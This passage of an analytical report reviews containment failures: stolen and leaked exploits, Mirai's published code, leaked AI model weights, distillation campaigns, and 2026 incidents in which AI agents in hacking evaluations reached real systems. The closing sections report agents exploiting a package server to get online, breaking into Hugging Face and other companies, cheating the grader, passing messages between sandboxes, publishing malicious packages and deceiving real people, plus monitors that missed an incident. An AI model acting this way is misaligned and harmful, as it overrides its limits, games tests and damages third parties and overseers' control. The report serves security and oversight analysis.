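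- In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company opened an internal inquiry, and Williams, whom it had just promoted to general manager, oversaw it.
- Early in 2025, Trenchant suspended one of Williams's subordinates, a developer, and later fired him. Williams let him take the blame.
- In June 2025, Williams agreed to sell an eighth component for $500,000. He delivered it days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts.
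- In August 2025, the agents confronted him with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

In February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, the Justice Department announced in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker.

Two and a half years passed between the first sale and the FBI's warning. Even after the warning, Trenchant's inquiry failed because the man in charge of it was the thief. Anyone who saw only the company's internal findings in early 2025 would have counted one leak, blamed the wrong person and assumed the leaking had stopped.

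Operation Zero's contracts also promised Williams further payments for support, such as supplying a working version after a software maker fixed a flaw. A stolen exploit normally loses value as fixes arrive, but an insider can keep it working. Williams kept selling even after he discovered that a broker in South Korea was reselling some of the code he had sold to the Russians.

The consequences for victims are much less clear. US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", as Smalley reports in *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker*. But prosecutors have never said which products the tools attacked, and the court closed the compensation hearing to the public. The $35 million loss that prosecutors cite matches an estimate Williams gave the FBI for just two of the eight components.

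### Coruna and its three users

A tool can also pass from one user to the next. Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones that run versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three very different users whom the group saw with the kit during 2025.

| When Google saw it | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|
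| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | A small number of chosen people |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users in one area who visited compromised Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Any vulnerable iPhone whose user visited one of many fake finance websites |

Each user targeted victims more broadly than the one before. The exploits stayed the same, but by the end of the year they delivered a payload that stole cryptocurrency and banking details, which a surveillance company's customer would not normally want. The mobile security company iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

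Google had captured only parts of the Coruna kit from its first two users, but it captured the whole kit from the criminals who used it later. The criminals carelessly deployed a debugging version on one site, which revealed the developers' internal names for the exploits and the kit. If the kit had stayed with its first known user, outsiders might still have only fragments of it.

Google does not know how Coruna changed hands, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. The transfer was a leak if someone stole the kit or resold it without authorisation, but the owner may have sold it deliberately. Apple had released fixes for many of the flaws by early 2025, and Coruna did not work on the latest version of iOS, so an owner might have been willing to sell the ageing kit to almost anyone.

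### Who built Coruna

The evidence suggests but does not prove that Coruna came from the United States. Google names no country but says the developers wrote their comments in native English. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, judged from the code that Coruna was very likely a US government tool. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Cole. It also relays a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools said anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit.

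Kaspersky has found a technical link between Coruna and Operation Triangulation, an earlier spying campaign that the company discovered in 2023 after it had infected iPhones on Kaspersky's own office network. Coruna exploits two of the same flaws, but that proves little, because the details had long been public and other people had written exploits for them. Kaspersky therefore compared the code. Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that one of the kit's five exploits for the core of iOS is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, and that the other four share its underlying code. In a press release, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author had written both sets of exploits.

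Kaspersky does not identify that author. Russia's security service blamed the United States for Triangulation in 2023 but published no technical proof. Kaspersky's comparison is strong evidence that Coruna and Triangulation have a common origin, but it would support an American origin for Coruna only if the Russian accusation were correct.

Coruna's leak may be connected to Williams, who worked at Trenchant and sold to a Russian broker, but this is unconfirmed. The dates allow it, and a suspected Russian group did use the kit. However, Schneier fairly describes TechCrunch's account of how the United States lost control of Coruna as "some speculation". Prosecutors have not identified the eight components, and the developer whom Trenchant fired heard from colleagues that the company was looking for stolen exploits for the Chrome browser, not for iPhones. A sale to Operation Zero also would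 not explain how a surveillance company's customer had Coruna before the Russian group appeared with it.

A strict count of leaks therefore has to treat Coruna as doubtful. The kit clearly spread far, but we can't tell what boundary its builder relied on until we know who the builder was. If the anonymous employees are right that the kit came from Trenchant, it counts as a leak, because Trenchant's customers did not include Russian spies or Chinese thieves.

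### DarkSword

A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, reached several users within about two months. From November 2025, Google saw it used in attacks on people in Saudi Arabia. Google also saw it used by a Turkish surveillance company with customers in Turkey and Malaysia, and then by the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes how each group had adapted the same code. The suspected Russian group's version contained a comment suggesting that its programmers did not know whether one part was necessary.

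This pattern may only mean that the developers had several customers, but what happened next looks more like a leak. By 24 March 2026, less than a week after Google's report, someone had posted a version on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026). The posting removed many of the obstacles to using the kit. "They are way too easy to repurpose," another iVerify co-founder said of the files, as quoted in TechRepublic's *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack*.

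Apple had fixed all six flaws by then, but up to a quarter of iPhones still ran iOS 18, which DarkSword attacks. Some experts interviewed for CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* feared that ordinary criminals would now have abilities once limited to states. Another saw proof that Apple's security works, since neither kit could break into a fully updated phone. Fully updated Windows computers were also protected from the leaked tools in April 2017, a month before WannaCry.

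### Mirai, whose author gave it away

Mirai is a program that hijacks poorly secured devices, such as home routers, cameras and video recorders, and joins them into a botnet, a network under one operator's control. Its operators use the botnet to take websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Mirai appeared in August 2016, and in September it took down the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs.

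Paras Jha, the American student who wrote the Mirai botnet malware, published its source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. He pleaded guilty the following year, along with two associates. According to his plea agreement, he released the code so that if investigators found it on his computers, he could plausibly say he had downloaded it like everyone else.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai until the end of February 2017 for *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a paper for that year's USENIX Security conference. They estimated the number of infected devices by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's distinctive attempts to find new victims. They also collected 1,028 samples of the program, partly by setting up decoy devices for it to infect, and used the samples to trace the servers that controlled each botnet. The internet company Akamai ran software that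 posed as an infected device and recorded the commands it received.

The samples included dozens of variants. The researchers found 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, which suggests many competing operators, although they could not prove that each cluster had a different owner. Akamai recorded about 64,000 attack orders, which the researchers reduced to 15,194 attacks by merging duplicates.

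New operators soon caused serious damage. On 21 October, three weeks after Jha published the code, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, and made many well-known websites hard to reach. The researchers traced that attack to a different cluster from the original botnet. In late November, another variant, which could infect an additional type of router, caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom and briefly raised the number of infected devices to a peak of 600,000. By the end of February the number had fallen to about 100,000, partly because Deutsche Telekom had fixed its customers' routers.

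The study is weaker evidence of how much harm the publication itself caused. Mirai had already infected between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September, before the code was public. Akamai began recording commands only three days before the release, and the researchers' decoys started in November, so there is almost no data from before the release for comparison. The number of separate operators and variants is the best sign of what publication changed, since people who had no part in building Mirai could now run and modify it.

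One of those modifications loosened a limit on which machines the program would try to infect. Jha's version had a list of about 340 million internet addresses to avoid, some of which belonged to the US Department of Defense. A later variant took the department off the list. Anyone with the source code can remove a limit written into it. The disk limit on the Xerox PARC worms was never tested in this way, because nobody else was rewriting the program.

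### Mirai's descendants, ten years later

Programs derived from Mirai still run some of the largest botnets in the world. Krebs reported in October 2025 that one of them, Aisuru, was built on the code published in 2016. Microsoft said that Aisuru attacked a single target on its cloud service on 24 October 2025 with 15.7 terabits of traffic per second from more than 500,000 internet addresses. In its threat report for the last quarter of 2025, the internet company Cloudflare described an attack of 31.4 terabits per second from Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf. Cloudflare estimated that the two botnets together contained one to four million devices.

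That attack was about 50 times as large as the one on Krebs's website in 2016. Some of the growth came from faster home internet connections and from later programmers adding much of their own code. The infected devices have also changed, and many of the newer ones are Android television boxes. But malware descended from Mirai has persisted for nearly a decade, despite Jha's conviction and repeated efforts by internet providers to clean up infected devices.

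Jha chose to publish Mirai's code, so he was not mistaken about being able to keep it to himself. There is also no sign that he expected other people to use it within any limits. He did wrongly think that publication would protect him, and Krebs publicly identified him less than four months later.

The manufacturers of the cameras and routers sold devices with default passwords that Mirai's author could list, and they evidently assumed that strangers would not take control of them. That assumption was about keeping intruders out of a product, not keeping software within a boundary, so it was not a containment assumption. If it counted, so would almost every successful hack of any product, and a rate of containment failure would mean little.

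Mirai therefore belongs in a separate list of deliberate releases. It is still good evidence of how long a release's effects can last once many people have a copy, because neither its author nor the police could withdraw the code after the first day.

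## AI model weights that left restricted distribution

An owner cannot withdraw an AI model's weights once they are public, just as Jha could not withdraw Mirai. At least four sets of weights that their owners meant to restrict became public between 2022 and 2024. The best known were those of Meta's language model LLaMA.

### LLaMA's first week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. It wanted to let researchers without large computing budgets study such models. Meta invited applications from academics, industry research laboratories, and people in government and civil society, and promised to decide case by case (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). The licence allowed only noncommercial use, with a focus on research, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

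Meta had therefore restricted the model to approved applicants and to noncommercial research. It is unclear how carefully it vetted the applicants. *The New York Times*, as quoted by VentureBeat, described people giving Meta an email address and downloading the model once the company had vetted them. Reddit users claimed that Meta had asked them very little, according to The Decoder. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access by July, but the number it had approved when the model leaked is not public.

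The restriction on who could have the weights lasted seven days. CyberScoop reported that someone posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan on Friday 3 March, and that it spread quickly online. The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down.

The leaker was probably an approved applicant. An independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn found that the torrent included a working link to Meta's servers, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. Meta disabled the link within two hours of shawwn publicising it. Shawwn then decided to make a replacement, and had a full copy on another company's servers ninety minutes later. Shawwn assumed that thousands of people downloaded the model from there.

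### How Meta and the senators responded

Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove shawwn's download tool, and GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, nearly all of them copies of the original repository. Its owner disputed the claim on 31 March. The takedown did not affect people who already had the files.

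In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (US Senate, 2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that, with so few protections, Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had assessed the risk of wider distribution. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

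LLaMA counts as a failed containment assumption, though Meta may not have held the assumption very firmly. Meta had said that access was restricted, and it disabled the link and sent takedown notices. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later testified under oath that the company had vetted the people who could download the model. The senators' suspicion still matters, because an owner who expects a leak has not been wrong about containment. In July 2023 Meta made the next version, Llama 2, widely available under a licence that permitted some commercial use.

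### What people did with LLaMA

Early users thought LLaMA was poor. According to shawwn, the cause was bad default settings in Meta's sample code, and with better ones the model felt close to GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's best-known models. On 6 March shawwn predicted that someone would turn LLaMA into a ChatGPT-style assistant within two years. Stanford researchers announced one, called Alpaca, a week later. They had trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total.

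Stanford soon took its public demo of Alpaca offline, partly because it gave false answers. The team also held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with Meta. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* called it ironic that careful researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors would use the leaked copy.

The senators warned of fraud, malware and harassment, but the only uses of LLaMA they could cite after three months were Alpaca and attempts to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. These examples are weak evidence of harm, but the lack of others is not good evidence of safety, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no records with its developer.

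### Why an owner cannot take weights back

A copy of a model's weights works without the developer, so an owner who wants it back has to find it, which can be impossible when even the person holding the copy cannot identify it. This can happen through merging, in which people blend weights from several models into a new one. In a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked whether an image model contained leaked weights from the company NovelAI. The model's maker thought it might, but had forgotten which models had gone into it.

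Developers protect their models in two main ways, and neither is reliable once someone else has the weights. Filters, which check requests and answers, stay on the developer's servers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is part of the weights, but whoever holds them can undo it with further training, which takes far less work than building the model did. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research, a US non-profit, reported that they had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving the model's general abilities.

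LLaMA had few safeguards against misuse to begin with. Two US senators complained that it would write a message impersonating someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

Leaked weights are harder to deal with than leaked exploits in one respect. Microsoft's update protected any computer that installed it from EternalBlue, but no update can make a leaked model stop working. The model only becomes less important as better ones appear, as happened to LLaMA within months.

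### NovelAI, Stable Diffusion XL and Miqu

NovelAI, a service run by the US company Anlatan, sells access to models that generate stories and images. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022 without giving customers the model weights. Three days later, an intruder broke into the company's code repositories, and its image models and software were soon circulating on 4chan.

Nearly two months later, Anlatan (2022) was still asking GitHub to remove links to the stolen files. The company listed one repository and 23 copies of it, and complained that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code. In August 2024, NovelAI itself published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use.

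When Stability AI announced the image model Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 in June 2023, it offered the weights to researchers who applied with an academic email address. Testers and some community creators also had early copies. The company planned to release an improved version to everyone in mid-July, so the restriction was meant to last only a few weeks. The model reached torrent sites before then, according to Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which also warned of malicious files posing as the leaked model. Soon afterwards, Stability AI appeared to make version 0.9 available to everyone without an announcement.

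An anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. People noticed that it performed well and resembled the models of Mistral, a French AI company, and within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", VentureBeat reported. Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with "a few selected customers".

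The leaked copy of Miqu was compressed and had a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. The watermark did not stop the leak, and Mensch did not say whether it helped identify the customer. Mistral apparently did not ask Hugging Face to take the model down. Instead, Mensch joked that the person who posted it "might consider attribution", according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

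| Model | Approved outside holders | Time to leak | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models | None known | 3 days after launch | Break-in |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers, number not public | 7 days after announcement | Probably an approved applicant |
| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | Approved researchers, testers and creators | Under 4 weeks after announcement | Unknown |
| Miqu | A few customers | About 4 months after initial training | Customer's employee |

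The times are only roughly comparable. Mistral has not said when its customers received Miqu, for example, so they may have held it for much less than four months. In at least one of the four cases, and probably more, someone with an authorised copy passed it on. Schulte at the CIA and Williams at Trenchant also had legitimate access to the tools they stole.

### The record of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their leading models closed. Customers send requests to the model and receive answers, but never get the weights. Microsoft and Amazon also run some of these models in their data centres.

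As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft or leak of the weights of any leading closed model from these three developers. The oldest of these models, OpenAI's GPT-3, has been closed since 2020 and has gone more than six years without a confirmed theft or leak.

This means that no leak is known, though one may have happened. The public record is probably close to complete for weights that someone posts online. Users connected Miqu with Mistral within days even though it had no name attached, and a leaked flagship model would attract far more attention. The record is much less informative about theft by someone who wants to keep the weights private. A government that stole a model could run it on its own computers for years without showing the results to anyone. Like the CIA, a laboratory might learn of a theft only if someone published what was taken.

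Leading laboratories have also had confidential information stolen. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, but is not known to have taken any weights. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of the break-in only when *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems.

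OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026 because of a packaging error. The code did not include the model's weights. Anthropic distributes Claude Code to customers, who use it to work with the model, but it does not distribute the weights, so the same error could not have exposed them.

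### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

People can also use a restricted model without obtaining its weights. OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and the company feared misuse.

Anthropic later confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but not that the access had occurred. Gizmodo relayed the account from Bloomberg, whose reporters had seen screenshots and a live demonstration from someone claiming to belong to the group using the model. The demonstration is better evidence of outside use than Anthropic's statement, but it came from an anonymous source.

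If the account is accurate, the weights stayed with Anthropic but the restrictions on using the model failed, since the group reportedly abused access it already had. Anthropic can therefore close an account, search its records and change the model's filters, none of which Meta could do about LLaMA. But closing an account does not undo what its user has already done, and in an afternoon someone using a model that finds software flaws could get results that remain useful after the account is closed.

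### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also capture some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Alpaca, an early public example of distilling someone else's model, learned to follow instructions by training on answers from an OpenAI model. The leading developers' terms forbid customers from building competing models this way.

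In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models.

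In September 2026, the US government made a broader accusation against six Chinese companies. The NSA, the FBI and CISA said the companies had extracted abilities from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies also raised the possibility that the Chinese government knew about the extraction, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

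The developers can see the accounts and traffic, so they are well placed to show that customers broke their terms. They are much less able to show how much the answers improved a rival's model, because the rival's training is hidden from them. They also have a commercial interest in attributing competitors' progress to copying.

In these distillation campaigns, the companies received the models' answers rather than their weights. A model trained on answers imitates the original and may be much weaker on tasks its makers did not ask about. But if the accusations are correct, restrictions on use failed repeatedly and on a large scale. Disguised accounts also mean that a developer may not know who its customers are. Anthropic warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so distillation can have some of the same consequences as a leak even though the weights stay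 with the developer.

### Why some weights leaked and others did not

The two groups differ most obviously in how many people held the files. Meta and Stability AI gave weights to many outsiders, any of whom could pass them on, while the leading laboratories give theirs to almost nobody. But keeping the number of holders low evidently isn't enough to prevent leaks, since Miqu leaked from a small group of customers and NovelAI's models leaked without any outside holders.

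Meta sent applicants a link to download the entire model, and the download was fast enough for shawwn to start using it within half an hour. A closed laboratory, by contrast, has no reason to let its weights leave its own or its partners' data centres, so it can treat any large outward transfer as suspicious. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

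The value of the weights could make a leak more or less likely. Mistral described Miqu as an old model, and Stability AI was about to give its model away, so neither had much reason to guard the files. A leading model is worth far more to its owner, who will spend more to protect it. It is also worth more to a thief, and the most capable thieves are the least likely to publish what they take. Some of the apparent difference between the groups could therefore arise because some leaks never become public.

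Better security could explain why some models stayed contained, but its effect is hard to separate from other factors. The companies with the most valuable models also tend to have the most money for security, the fewest outside holders and the strictest control of files. Because the contained models differ from the leaked ones in all these ways at once, four leaks are not enough to tell which matters most. The NovelAI case comes closest to isolating the effect of security, because the company kept its weights in-house and sold access to them, much as the leading laboratories do. Its leak suggests that security matters even when nobody outside has the files, but one break-in at a small company is weak evidence.

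A list of leaks also leaves out restricted models that outsiders held without leaking them. In 2019 OpenAI shared the largest version of GPT-2 with a few research partners but withheld it from the public for nine months, then published the weights itself. No leak is known from before that release, though GPT-2 resembled two models that did leak. It had few outside holders, like Miqu, and a wider release was always possible, as with Stable Diffusion XL.

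## AI agents that reached real systems from test environments

Keeping a model's weights on its developer's computers does not limit what the model does while it runs. Between July and September 2026, four leading AI developers and AISI, the British testing institute, acknowledged that agents they were testing or training had acted on real outside systems in ways nobody had approved.

Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations. Before releasing a model, a developer measures how well it can hack, usually by asking it to break into a mock target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The developer switches off the filters that block hacking in the public product, because they would hide what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledged after its own incidents that doing so is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

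### OpenAI's package server

The best-known incident came from ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it described its test environment as "highly isolated". Agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network. That server was connected to the internet so that it could fetch new packages, and agents got online by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in its software.

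The agents then looked for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered accounts on four other services, using login details that people had left exposed online.

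The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read a public version of the grading code and concluded that the flag alone would not be enough, but OpenAI's own version accepted the flag alone.

OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but they began leaving notes on the package server, which became a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used it between 7 and 13 July. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), saw the two halves of a worm in this: a message that hijacks an agent, and an agent that carries the message to the next one. Isolating each sandbox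 gave little protection once all of them could reach the same server.

### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through the package server | A team noticed forbidden access around this time, but the leaders of the July response did not grasp what was going on |
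| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the package server | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the server offline and blocked the route they had used |
| 8 July | Agents got back online, a day after evaluations resumed | None |
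| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster and set off an alert | Staff investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | OpenAI tied the intrusion to its own tests |

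OpenAI took 55 days from the first unintended internet access, and 12 days from the renewed access in July, to connect its agents with the intrusion. Its monitoring raised alarms and its staff investigated them, but nobody put the findings together. The responders on 27 June identified the message board and saw that agents were using the server to move through the network. On-call staff decided at that point that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

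A week later, the people leading the outage response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a compromised server, repaired it and restarted the evaluations within two days. The repair kept the agents offline for only about a day after that.

Missing the warnings may also have made the break-in more likely. The research model that drove it was being trained while the message board and the internet access were open. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an undetected gap in a training environment can affect how a model behaves in later tests.

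The alert on 19 July was partly luck, because it came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model. It might eventually have traced the intrusion to OpenAI, because its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

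Independent investigators have checked only part of this account. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI without payment. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focuses on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Redwood Research notes that the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope.

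The history of the missed warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's own account, although the security company CrowdStrike helped it validate key findings. A company has little reason to invent such failures, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has listed all of them.

### One contractor and four developers

In Anthropic's incidents, the internet connection was already open, so the agents had no barrier to break. All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the testing company Irregular, which works for several AI developers.

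- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, which reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and one of them gave the model access to a security company's database.
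- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Other developers had similar incidents with the same contractor, Irregular. In early August, OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, again because the fictional target had the same name as a real one. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet.

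Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly left internet access open. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta's statement, as CTV News quotes it, mentions no changes. On 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta to question its sandboxing, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

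Google followed on 18 September, confirming that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular attributed these incidents to the same security issues (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said that in each case the model stopped once it determined that the company was real.

Meta's incident counts as an escape, as Anthropic's do, although an Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that it did not involve a "sandbox escape". The spokesperson was right in the sense that the model did not have to break anything.

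It is unclear who was responsible for closing the connection. Irregular told *The Wall Street Journal* that Gemini was not supposed to be able to get online. But a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they may have had different expectations of how the tests would run. Anthropic said neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Each company could have assumed the other had checked it.

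These disclosures cover at least nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. The incidents are much weaker evidence than nine unrelated failures, because they all came from one contractor's test environments and apparently from much the same fault. But four developers with large security teams relied on those environments, and none is known to have found the open connection before late July.

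### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic has described its search for incidents in more detail than the other developers. The search had three stages.

1. **The first search.** Anthropic began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It used AI agents to search the transcripts of the 141,006 runs, and by the next day it had found the first three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.
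2. **The missing set.** In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff came across the set that the first search had missed. The January incident in it brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.
3. **The wider scan.** The first pass over the 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged about 2 percent of them. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

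The first search went wrong mainly because Anthropic did not have a complete list of the environments with internet access. The January incident was in none of the 141,006 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed it. The wider scan avoided this problem by looking for signs of access instead of relying on staff to know where access was possible.

The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show how many unknown ones it would miss. In a separate test, Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The wider scan did find this incident, but it could have missed a less conspicuous one. Its result also does not rule out any number of milder incidents.

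Live monitoring could have caught these incidents much sooner. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, enough time for staff to intervene. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its recent security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

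### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information about their environment, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped on its own.

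By 31 August the company was describing two alignment problems as well as a security failure. In its full assessment, it called the first "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The second was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Opus 4.7's behaviour is better evidence of recklessness, because it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise.

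The research model's decision to stop now looks less reassuring, because the model usually continued its attack when Anthropic reran the incident from various points. Anthropic also conceded that it had made overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the new explanation shows that a developer who puts a model in a poorly checked environment is also relying on a second unsafe assumption, that the model will stop when it reaches something real. Two of the three models that Anthropic studied in depth did not stop.

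METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days investigators spent at OpenAI. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

### The UK institute's open connection

AISI intentionally allowed internet access, and the barrier around its internal systems held. The 122 runs covered seven models and compared two simulated networks.

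The failed assumption was about how the agents would behave. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Agents contacted real people under false identities and tried to get them to accept or run malicious code. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

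AISI found its problem faster than the developers found theirs. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so an agent that behaved just as badly over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

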